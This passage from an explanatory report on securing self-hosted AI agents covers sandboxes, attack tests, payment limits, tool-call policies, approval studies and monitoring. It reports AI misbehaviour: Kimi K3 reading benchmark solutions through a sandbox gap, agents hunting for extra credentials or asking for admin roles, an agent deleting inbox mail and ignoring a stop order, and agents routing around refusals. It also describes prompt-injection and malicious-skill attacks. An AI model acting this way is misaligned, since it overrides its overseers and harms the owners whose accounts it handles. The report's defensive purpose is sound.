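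*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have escaped misconfigured or flawed sandboxes even at leading AI companies. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves OpenShell's supervisor into a second virtual machine, which the processor protects from both the agent and the host computer. This made 12 agent tasks take 7% longer on average. The tests ran on a development board that imitates the necessary hardware, because no commercial chip offered it yet.

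Better engineering can't guarantee that a sandbox has the right rules, because these depend on what the operator wants. NVIDIA's "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether the permissions stay within a boundary the operator defined. It can find an entry that grants too much, but the operator still has to choose the right boundary.

Many rules that people want also can't be written as a list of files and addresses. Zheng and colleagues studied the written instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. About 83% concerned actions that software could observe on the computer, but only about a quarter of those included all the details needed to enforce them. Enforcing "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, requires knowing which tests the project has and what the agent has already done. The joinery has similar rules, such as paying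 for timber only after somebody has checked the delivery. ActPlane lets the agent turn such instructions into exact rules, which can add to the owner's restrictions but not loosen them.

### Four agents under attack

Pirch and colleagues tested how well these protections work in practice. They compared OpenClaw with IronClaw, a rewrite designed for security; Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, mostly with the recommended default settings, and used an open-weight Qwen model. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but they turned it on, as its documentation recommends.

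The 16 attacks tested came either from someone with permission to message the agent or from a malicious skill. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened to files and connections, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

The table gives the number of successful attacks. Some attacks did not apply to IronClaw or Nanobot, for example because the agent lacked the feature under attack.

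| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised commands or code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protected files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
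| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference in the five tests in the third row. OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox, failed all five, while Nanobot passed them all. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed one because of what Pirch and colleagues call minor mistakes.

Most of Pirch and colleagues' evidence about what fixes a weakness comes from comparing different programs, because they did not add a protection to one agent and repeat the attacks. NemoClaw comes closest to a before-and-after test because it puts a sandbox around OpenClaw without modifying it. The sandbox stopped five attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw. The container and its file rules probably stopped four of them, which tried to overwrite the agent's code, change its settings or collect secrets. The network gate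 stopped the fifth, which tried to make the agent visit an arbitrary web address.

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One user could find out what another had told the agent, and a user could make the agent send messages to outsiders. A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't prevent the first attack, because both users' conversations are inside it. If the bookkeeper discusses wages with the joinery's agent, an apprentice who also uses it may be able to get the figures from it. Pirch and colleagues recommend giving each user separate session storage and a separate workspace, and giving each tool call only the data it needs. They found no deliberate attempt at this in any of the four agents.

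They also repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three closed models:

| Backend model | Attacks that worked on OpenClaw (of 16) | Attacks that worked on IronClaw (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B (open-weight) | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

OpenClaw withstood eleven attacks with GPT-5.5 that succeeded with Qwen, so an owner who switched to Qwen to save money would become vulnerable to all eleven. IronClaw's results hardly changed from model to model, because most of its protection is in the agent software. The lower figures for OpenClaw also somewhat understate its vulnerability. Pirch and colleagues stopped adapting the attacks on it to save money, and they expect that better-written attacks would have succeeded more often.

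All these results are for versions from spring 2026. Pirch and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may have since fixed some of them.

### What two commercial products lacked

Companies with formal security reviews can release vulnerable agents, just as young open-source projects can. In 2025 a team at IBM Research carried out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses, on two proprietary agent products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team could run its own commands on the machines behind both.

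One product that repaired bugs in software projects ran on open models hosted by its maker. Its developers relied on users' approval and a list of permitted commands. Neither was enough, because attackers could hide instructions where the person approving the work would not see them, and some permitted commands could do more than the developers realised. Once past these safeguards, testers inside the container could reach storage with copies of other projects' code.

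The second product let customers build their own agents, with tools that ran the customers' code. Its container allowed connections to any outside address, restricted few system calls and held certificates and internal addresses that the agents didn't need.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend that all operators treat code run by an agent as untrusted, and that they:

- run it in a container, under an account with few rights, with kernel rules for files and system calls;
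- permit outgoing connections only to listed addresses;
- build the container from a minimal set of programs, with no leftover secrets;
- decide each tool request by its circumstances, such as who asked and how sensitive the data is;
- check both the text that reaches the agent and the requests that it makes;
- keep logs of the agent's steps as well as of its effects.

The first three would have limited the damage in both tests even after an attacker had misled the model. Few small firms could do all this themselves. Eykholt and colleagues accept that agents now require more expertise than typical developers and users have, and they call for ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call. OpenShell is one attempt to provide such a sandbox.

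The second product also shows that a sandbox can restrain someone who doesn't want it. Customers write the tools, but the company runs the machines, so a customer can't simply switch the sandbox off the way the joinery's fraudster, who owns the computer, can.

### Memory, skills and timers that outlast a session

An agent that runs for months keeps its memory and scheduled jobs from one session to the next. A false note in its memory can outlast the email that caused it. If hidden text gets the agent to schedule a nightly job, that job can keep doing damage after the conversation is deleted.

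Pirch and colleagues separate an agent's persistent state, which includes its identity, memory, skills and permissions, from its ephemeral state, such as the task queue, session history and tool outputs. The agent can do without the ephemeral state, so an operator can delete it after each task. But the agent may already have copied something harmful from it into its persistent memory.

Sandboxes do little to protect an agent's memory. One of the 16 attacks used a malicious skill to overwrite the memory, and it worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The attack did not apply to IronClaw. File rules are a poor defence because an agent needs permission to write to its own memory.

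The operator can use a disposable workspace for a single job. The joinery's owner could have the agent open attachments in a fresh container that holds only that job's files, save the result and delete the container. This removes anything a hostile attachment left there, if the deletion is complete. In the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, stored data survived from one container to the next, so one customer could have seen files from another's session.

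An agent that needs its memory can't start fresh for every job, but its operator can reset it from time to time. In their experiments, Pirch and colleagues saved a snapshot of each virtual machine just after setup and restored it before every test, so that no attack could influence the next one. An operator could do the same every week, but the agent would forget whatever it had learned since the snapshot.

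The snapshot also has to be older than the problem. If the agent wrongly noted in January that the timber merchant had changed banks, a snapshot from February contains the same error. The owner can keep several dated snapshots. Alternatively, the owner can restore skills, timers and settings from checked copies and read through the memory notes before restoring them, which takes more patience than skill. The owner could also keep checked skills in a read-only folder, but the agent could then no longer improve them.

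Resetting a sandbox may not clear its network permissions. Destroying and recreating an OpenShell sandbox removes the addresses an operator has approved, but NVIDIA says NemoClaw's own commands for rebuilding or copying a sandbox keep the current rules. If the joinery's owner once approved the file-sharing site by mistake and later rebuilds the sandbox with NemoClaw to get a clean start, the site will still be allowed. A reset also can't reverse a payment or retrieve a customer list that has already been sent.

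### The Kimi K3 dispute

When a sandboxed agent reaches something it shouldn't, people may disagree about whether the model or the sandbox was at fault. In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagreed about an evaluation of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) recounts the dispute, partly from Frontier's statements to Wired.

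Frontier was testing Kimi K3's skill at defensive cybersecurity when the model found that it could reach the internet, downloaded the test's files from GitHub and read the solutions. It did not attack any outside system. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged "a leak in the sandbox" but said that the model's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails. AISI, which makes the testing tool that Frontier used, blamed Frontier's configuration.

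The tool, Inspect, can run a model's tool calls in several ways. Callahan writes that it uses no sandbox by default. If an evaluator chooses a Docker container, Inspect generates settings that restrict internet access, but the evaluator can override them. AISI deliberately leaves this choice to the evaluator because its own cybersecurity tests often allow internet access to find out what a model can do at its best. Frontier says it used what it understood to be the default for this type of evaluation.

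If Callahan's description of Inspect is right, the model could have reached the internet because there was no sandbox, someone had overridden the restriction, or the restriction failed. AISI denies that the framework was flawed. In the first two cases, the configuration was at fault, and "escaped" is misleading. Frontier's objection would then be to the design of the tool, which it thinks should isolate the model fully unless the evaluator asks for less. That criticism is reasonable, because with that default, someone who misreads the settings ends up with too much protection rather than too little.

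The model's decision to read the answers is evidence that Kimi K3 will take a shortcut when one is available, and an operator should expect it to do so again. It is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is worse than other models, because Callahan does not report that Frontier ran other models with the same settings and instructions. Closed models have also behaved badly with internet access. In AISI's tests that July, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models created fake online identities and tried to talk software developers into approving malicious code, though AISI had turned their safeguards off.

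The configuration matters more to an operator because it will still apply after the next change of model. OpenShell blocks every address until somebody lists it, which is the default that Frontier prefers. Whichever sandbox the joinery's owner chooses, a simple test is more reliable than the manual's description of the defaults. Before giving the agent the mailbox password, the owner can try to open an unlisted website from inside the sandbox and check that it fails.

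## Limits on accounts, tools and spending

If a sandbox lets the joinery's agent contact the bank, the agent can make any payment the bank will accept. So the owner also needs to limit what the agent can do with the services it can reach, for example by restricting whom it can pay, how much and how often.

### Credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that a program may act for an account. The joinery's owner gave the agent the mailbox password and full access to the bank account, which is far more than it needs to pay invoices. Under least privilege, the agent would get a narrower credential that lets it see transactions and pay listed suppliers, but not add payees or raise the account's limits. The credential could also expire after an hour, so a thief who copied it would have little time to use it. Whether the owner can get such credentials depends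 on the bank and the mail provider.

Agents misuse broad credentials even when nobody is attacking the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to log in to a service partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other keys. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

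An operator can also let the agent use a key that the agent can't read. For example, a separate program outside the agent's sandbox can hold the bank key. The agent sends a payment request to this program, which adds the key and forwards the request to the bank. A hijacked agent can't reveal the key because it never has access to it. But it can still request payments, so the program also needs rules about which requests to forward.

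Marron (2026), in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, combines the two in a design for a programming language. The model that reads a message has no access to the payment token. Only the payment function receives the token, together with a spending limit, and it applies a rule that in simplified form is:

```
make payment(payee, amount) only if
    amount > 0
    and (amount <= limit
         or the owner has approved this payee and this amount)
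```

The approval covers one payee and one amount, so an owner who approves 1,450 euros for the timber merchant has not approved a second payment of 1,600 euros, or any payment to someone else.

### Rules for tool calls

The simplest rule for tools is an allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use and blocks all others. Allowlists are often too coarse: the joinery's agent needs the payment tool, but an allowlist that includes it permits payments to anyone. Lists of permitted commands have a similar weakness. The developers of one product that Eykholt and colleagues tested had blocked an option of the file-search command `find` that runs other programs, but overlooked a second option that does the same.

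More precise rules also cover a tool's arguments, such as the payee and the amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of such rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the user asks the agent to pay the timber merchant, the first rules might permit only a search for the merchant's emails. Once the agent has found the invoice, the model might propose a rule that permits one payment of 1,450 euros.

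Before a rule change takes effect in Progent, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the rules, but changes that widen them need approval. So even if hidden text fools the model that writes the rules, it can't widen them unless someone approves.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. These runs imitated a careless user by automatically approving every change that widened the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed each of those changes on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of all permission changes needed a review.

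CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, bases its rules on where each piece of information came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains the design. Applied to the joinery, it would work like this:

1. The owner writes "Pay the timber merchant's latest invoice." A planning model reads this request but never the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
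2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the two values.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules, for example that an account number must come from the owner's supplier list.

Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The text can still change the account number, which the rule in step 4 is meant to catch. The rule would also block an honest supplier's new account number, so the owner would have to confirm real changes.

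Fixing the plan in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen, because the plan needs branches for whatever the screen might show. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that attackers can steer such an agent down a branch they prefer by displaying misleading content.

To keep an agent from paying the same bill twice, a rule has to check earlier payments. Checking where a value came from or restricting payments to listed payees would not prevent the duplicate. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system whose rules can use the records behind a tool call as well as the call itself.

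### What later tests found

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems against adaptive attacks, in which another model rewrote each planted instruction up to six times, based on which versions had worked. The table gives the results for one of the backend models, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
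|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 16 | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Progent | 13 of 16 | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| CaMeL | 6 of 16 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it made the agent fail at most of its work. Few owners would keep a system that handled their invoices this badly. Progent stopped about half of the adapted attacks, and the agent completed two fewer tasks than without it.

CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller drop in task completion. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), agents under attack completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a completion rate of only 29.9% with CaMeL even without an attack, compared with 60.8% for Progent.

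The tests used different models, which probably explains part of the gap. The setup also matters because CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it receives any tool's output, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's tools come without such descriptions and that CaMeL's developers added them for their own tests. An operator would have to do the same for every tool.

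These rules do not depend on who serves the model. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on their own hardware. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small test on a weak model, and they did not try stronger, automatically optimised attacks.

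Installing Progent can be as simple as redirecting the agent's connections to its model and tool servers. However, this setup doesn't cover tools built into the agent software, so an agent with a built-in tool for running commands could get around Progent.

### Limits over time

An agent that runs all day can obey a limit on every action and still lose a lot of money. Suppose the owner caps each run at $5 in model fees. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, so it can spend

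48 × $5 = $240 a day,

or $7,200 in a 30-day month, without ever breaking the cap. Payments add up in the same way. If the agent may pay up to 500 euros without approval, a hijacked agent that sends 499 euros to a thief in each run loses 23,952 euros in a day.

An agent that runs continuously needs spending limits per day and per month as well as per action. The running total has to carry over from one run to the next, and the agent must not be able to change it, so it can't be kept in the agent's memory files. An owner who doesn't want to build this can open a second bank account without an overdraft and transfer only enough for the week's invoices. The agent then can't lose more than the balance, whichever model it uses and however it splits the payments.

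An owner who runs the model on an office computer pays no fee per request, so a cap on model fees would have no effect. Limits on the agent's payments still matter just as much.

### Li and Zhao's argument

All these limits sit outside the model. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that they have to, because no amount of training can do the same job. Their argument has four steps:

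1. An action is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted. If auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses and *A* is the authority granted, the action is harmful when auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*, meaning that auth(*a*) is not wholly contained in *A*.
2. The grant *A* is absent from the text the model sees. An order to delete user 7731 reads the same whether or not the user authorised it.
3. Training can only teach a model to respond to what it sees. It therefore learns wording that tends to accompany attacks, and not whether an action is authorised.
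4. So training can't keep actions within *A*. A check outside the model, which has access to *A*, must compare each action with it.

At the joinery, *A* might be payments of up to 1,500 euros to accounts on the supplier list. The timber merchant's 1,450 euros are within *A* only if they go to the account on the list, not to a thief's. A simple program can tell the difference by comparing two account numbers, without understanding the email.

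Li and Zhao also count it as harmful when an agent obeys an instruction from an untrusted source. They argue that the model's text doesn't reveal this either.

Their evidence comes from three of their own earlier studies. In the first, models trained to reject planted instructions had learned to react to wording, and a single word typical of attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%.

The second study used such models to run agents. They failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They could also be less safe. The original model refused a planted request that presented deleting a user account as a product test, but the trained model carried out attacks of this kind 78% of the time.

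The third study involved no defence training and no attacker. Even the best model chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests, and models used only the authority they needed from start to finish in under 15% of requests. Li and Zhao attribute this to broad tools being easier to call. A tool limited to one folder requires the model to name the folder, while a tool for the whole account may require no input.

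### Where the premises are weak

The second step is too strong, because an owner can write the grant into the prompt: "Pay only suppliers on this list, up to 1,500 euros each." The model's input then includes *A*, and training can make the model better at following such instructions. Similarly, in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and judges whether the user authorised each action. Anthropic reports that this second model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

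Stating an agent's permissions in the prompt therefore helps, but it does not enforce them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Training also helps more than Li and Zhao's examples suggest. In tests by Shi and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded 4.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them, and 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o. But these were fixed attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time. Adding Progent to Meta-SecAlign-70B cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 4.8% to 0.3%. Li and Zhao see outside checks as a reason to remove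 trained defences, but this result suggests keeping both.

Deciding who specifies *A* is harder. A list and a limit are enough for invoices, but nobody can list in advance every action that "sort out the office while I'm away" might require. Li and Zhao call this an open problem. In the *Agent-Sentry* (2026) comparison, the rules for Progent and CaMeL drew on a full description of the benchmark's tools and data, but the joinery's owner has no such description.

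Ma and colleagues show that Progent can greatly reduce how much open-ended work an agent completes. On a benchmark whose tasks are more open-ended than AgentDojo's, an agent with GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Vague requests also help attackers. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks on the same model without a defence succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request spelled everything out, and 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list".

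The first step also has a gap, because an action can stay within *A* and still do harm. If the agent pays the timber merchant twice, each payment goes to a listed supplier and is below the limit. If the owner grants payments "to the account named on the invoice", the grant also covers payment to a thief who has altered the invoice. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested limits on delegated authority with a deliberately compromised model, describes 14 cases (78%) in which the attack used the same type of action as the real task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying inside the permitted workspace.

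The gap is widest when the operator is uncooperative. A fraudster who uses an agent to send false invoices also defines *A*, the set of permitted actions, and includes sending false invoices in it. Checking actions against the grant protects whoever made the grant, so Li and Zhao's argument applies only to operators who want limits.

### How well people review requests

An owner who can't write a rule in advance can have the agent ask each time. Yan found that most people prefer this. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

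| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person | 53.9% |
| The person's standing rules | 39.6% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most of its rules left the decision until the assistant asked for permission. When it asked, people approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. They were most lenient about actions that seemed helpful. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant make an unrequested phone call to the airport, while 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three complete designs and recruited part of the third group later, so it isn't clear why standing rules did worse.

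In a study, Anthropic had 1,053 professional testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference between the studies. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an owner with a real bank account. Anthropic published the figures while making auto mode the default, and reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

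In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting, when people seem to pay more attention. The agent may still depart from an approved plan, so this doesn't replace the other limits.

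*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that poor user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

### Which actions merit a request

Owners can preserve their attention by answering fewer requests. A sandbox can take over many of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. For the rest, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person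 only about what remains. At the joinery, the result might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a customer | Allow | The owner can delete a bad draft |
| Pay a listed supplier's usual account, within the limits | Allow | The daily limit caps the loss |
| Pay more than the limit | Ask | A large payment is hard to recover |
| Pay a new or changed account | Ask | The new details may come from a thief |
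| Change the supplier list, the limits or these rules | Never | The agent could remove every other limit |

With these rules, the owner might see a few requests a week. Each should state the effect in plain words, for example that the timber merchant's account number differs from the one used last month. The owner can then phone the merchant on a number already on file.

Requests also arrive when nobody is at work, so the software should treat no answer from the owner as a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a refusal must cover more than the one command. If the owner rejects a payment to a new account, for example, the rules should block every payment to that account, whichever tool the agent tries next.

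## Monitoring an agent that no provider watches

No set of rules covers every mistake, so the joinery's owner also needs a way to find out what the agent has done. Monitoring means recording an agent's actions and alerting someone when an action looks wrong, while blocking stops an action before it takes effect. A monitor protects the joinery only if someone can act on its alerts in time. If an alert about a wrong payment arrives at 2 a.m. and the owner reads it at 8, the money may already be gone, unless the bank holds the agent's payments until the next working day so that the owner can still cancel.

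ActPlane enforces rules in the kernel. A rule can notify the agent of a problem, block the action, or kill the process that attempted it. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 sequences of actions. It detected 77.2% of the 114 that broke a rule, but it also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 that did not. An owner who received that many false alarms would probably stop reading them.

### Five points of observation

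An operator can watch an agent at the model server, in the agent software, in the operating system, at the network boundary and at the service the agent acts on. Suppose the joinery runs Qwen on the office computer and has no rule about whom the agent may pay. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a scheduled job reads the timber merchant's invoice. Hidden text in the invoice gives a different account number, and the agent pays 1,450 euros to a thief.

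| Point | What it shows of this payment | What it misses | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | The invoice with its hidden text, and the model's request to pay | Effects that the tools don't report back to the model | The owner, or the host if the model runs elsewhere |
| Agent software | The job that started the run, the payment tool and its result | What other programs do once the software has started them | The owner |
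| Operating system | The processes, files and connections involved | The reason for them, and what happened at the bank | The owner |
| Network boundary | A connection to the bank, with its time and the program that made it | The payee and the amount, which are encrypted | The owner, or whoever runs the network |
| Bank | The transfer and the account that received it | The invoice and the hidden text | The bank |

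Traffic at the model server is the best evidence of why the agent made a payment, but someone has to save it. Operators who use a remote model can send its traffic through a logging service, though one more company then holds the firm's mail. Cloudflare's *Logging* describes a service that stores prompts, responses, token counts and costs.

The agent software OpenClaw keeps an audit record by default, because a record turned on after an incident can't explain it. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the record never contains prompts, messages or the arguments of tool calls. If a scheduled job made a payment at 2 a.m. on a weekend, the record would show that the payment tool ran and finished, but not the payee or the amount. The payee would be in the session transcript, which OpenClaw stores separately. By default, a May 2026 version of OpenClaw removed the sessions of finished scheduled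 jobs after 24 hours if they had run in isolation, so an owner who returned on Monday might find only the audit entry.

The audit record also has gaps. It goes back 30 days at most, and OpenClaw can lose entries when it crashes or its queue is full. OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing", so the owner can't use the record to prove that a payment did not happen.

Records from the operating system and the network boundary would show nothing unusual here, because the agent connects to the bank every day. They are more useful for detecting other harms, such as the attempt to upload the customer list to an unlisted site.

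The bank's record is the only one of the five that proves the money moved, and the agent can't edit it. The bookkeeper will find a payment to a thief or a bill that the agent paid twice by comparing each week's bank statement with the supplier list and the delivery notes. This check works with any model and agent software, but it usually comes too late to stop the payment.

### Recording in the operating system

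The agent software's log may not record what a script does after it starts. An ordinary system recorder shows that a program opened a file, but not what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder for Linux that combines the two kinds of information. It captures the messages between the agent and its model, and links each of the model's replies to the actions that follow, using their timing, the processes that started them and details such as file names. Another language model then reviews the combined record. In one test, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the reviewing model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. Recording slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

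These links are weaker when an effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder designed for delayed effects. Suppose an email persuades the joinery's agent to set up an hourly job that connects to a stranger's server. AgentLoupe would trace it like this:

1. The agent sends the email to the model. The recorder gives this exchange a number.
2. The agent writes a script and an entry in the computer's own scheduler. The recorder attaches the number to both files.
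3. An hour later, when the agent may no longer be running, the scheduler opens the files and runs the script. The recorder passes the number on to the new process.
4. The script connects to the stranger's server. The recorder attaches the number to the connection too.

The owner can then start from the suspicious connection and find the email that caused it. Bao and colleagues tested the recorder on a job of this kind and on an instruction that one session left in a file for a later session to read. The recorder traced both to their source and slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. However, they set up both attacks themselves, and they have not measured how often the recorder labels the wrong file or loses a link.

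The owner would need to check both recorders before using them with a local model. They read the model traffic where a program encrypts it, but a model server on the same computer often accepts unencrypted requests. The owner might have to record those requests at the server instead.

### ClawKeeper

Most owners will not read system records every day, so they need software that examines the records for them. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, describes a security system for OpenClaw with three layers:

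- *Skills* put written safety rules into the agent's prompt and schedule regular security scans. They work only if the model follows the rules.
- *A plugin* runs inside OpenClaw. It logs prompts, replies and tool calls, looks for known attack patterns and unsafe settings, and flags changes to important configuration files.
- *A Watcher* is a separate copy of OpenClaw that does no other work. The plugin sends it a live account of each session, and it can make the working agent stop or wait for the owner's approval.

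Liu and colleagues consider the Watcher the safest layer because it runs outside the agent it supervises, so the agent can't uninstall it even if told to. In demonstrations, the Watcher paused an agent that was about to run a disguised command and another that had made too many tool calls in one turn. It also stopped an agent whose user had told it to keep retrying a failed command.

Researchers tested ClawKeeper and seven other open-source tools on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, with the open-weight model GLM-5 as the backend. Two people reviewed each run. A defence counted as successful if it detected and blocked the attack without disrupting legitimate work.

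| Type of attack | ClawKeeper | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in outside material | 90% | 65% |
| Leaks of passwords and private data | 85% | 70% |
| Actions beyond the agent's permissions | 85% | 60% |
| Destructive commands | 90% | 45% |
| Changes to configuration files | 90% | 65% |
| Unsafe settings | 85% | 65% |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% |

ClawKeeper stopped about 123 of the 140 attacks. No other tool covered more than three of the categories. ClawKeeper's broader coverage is partly by design, because it combines functions from several existing tools, while some of the others do only one job.

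Liu and colleagues built both the tool and the test, so the attacks may resemble the ones they designed the defences against. The results also don't include OpenClaw running GLM-5 without an added tool, so they don't show how many of the attacks, if any, GLM-5 refused by itself. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test could not measure how often ClawKeeper interrupts harmless work. A joinery that pays dozens of ordinary invoices for every false one needs that figure at least as much as the success rate.

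A local Watcher roughly doubles the load on the computer, which may be too much for an office machine that already runs the model. The alternative is a Watcher on a remote server, which can supervise many agents at once but requires the owner to send it the contents of the agent's sessions.

### What self-hosting loses and gains

A provider that compares accounts might notice that a thief has sent the same altered invoice to 300 firms, while the joinery sees only its own copy. A large provider also has staff who investigate alerts and can suspend an account at night.

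An honest owner may lose less than this suggests. Providers mainly monitor for customers who misuse the model, and a polite request to pay 1,450 euros does not look like misuse. The provider also can't check the office computer or the bank statement. The owner's biggest loss would be having a person to respond to alerts, but a small firm could pay an IT contractor to do that. If several firms shared a remote Watcher, its operator could also restore part of the wider view by comparing their alerts.

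A self-hosting operator loses the provider's monitoring but gains a fixed model version. *Responsibility follows control* points out that the provider of a hosted closed model decides when to update it. If a self-hosted agent starts to behave differently while its weights stay the same, the operator can rule out a silent model update and look instead at the agent's memory, its skills and the mail it has read. An update to OpenClaw or the model server can also change the agent's behaviour, so the operator should record their versions too.

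The operator can also save every prompt and all of the model's reasoning text. OpenClaw leaves internal reasoning out of the data it exports, even when the operator turns on the export of other content, so the operator would have to save the reasoning at the model server. The saved reasoning may help explain why the agent trusted an invoice, but a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe what led to its answer. The tool calls and the bank statement are better evidence of what the agent did.

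The third gain is access to activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Yang and colleagues used patterns in these numbers to discourage harmful searches during training, which suggests that a monitor could use them too. But the usual request format returns only text and tool calls. To build a detector, the owner would need different model-server software and labelled examples, and would probably have to rebuild the detector after changing models. A research group or security company could do this, but it is not yet practical for a joinery.

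### After an alert

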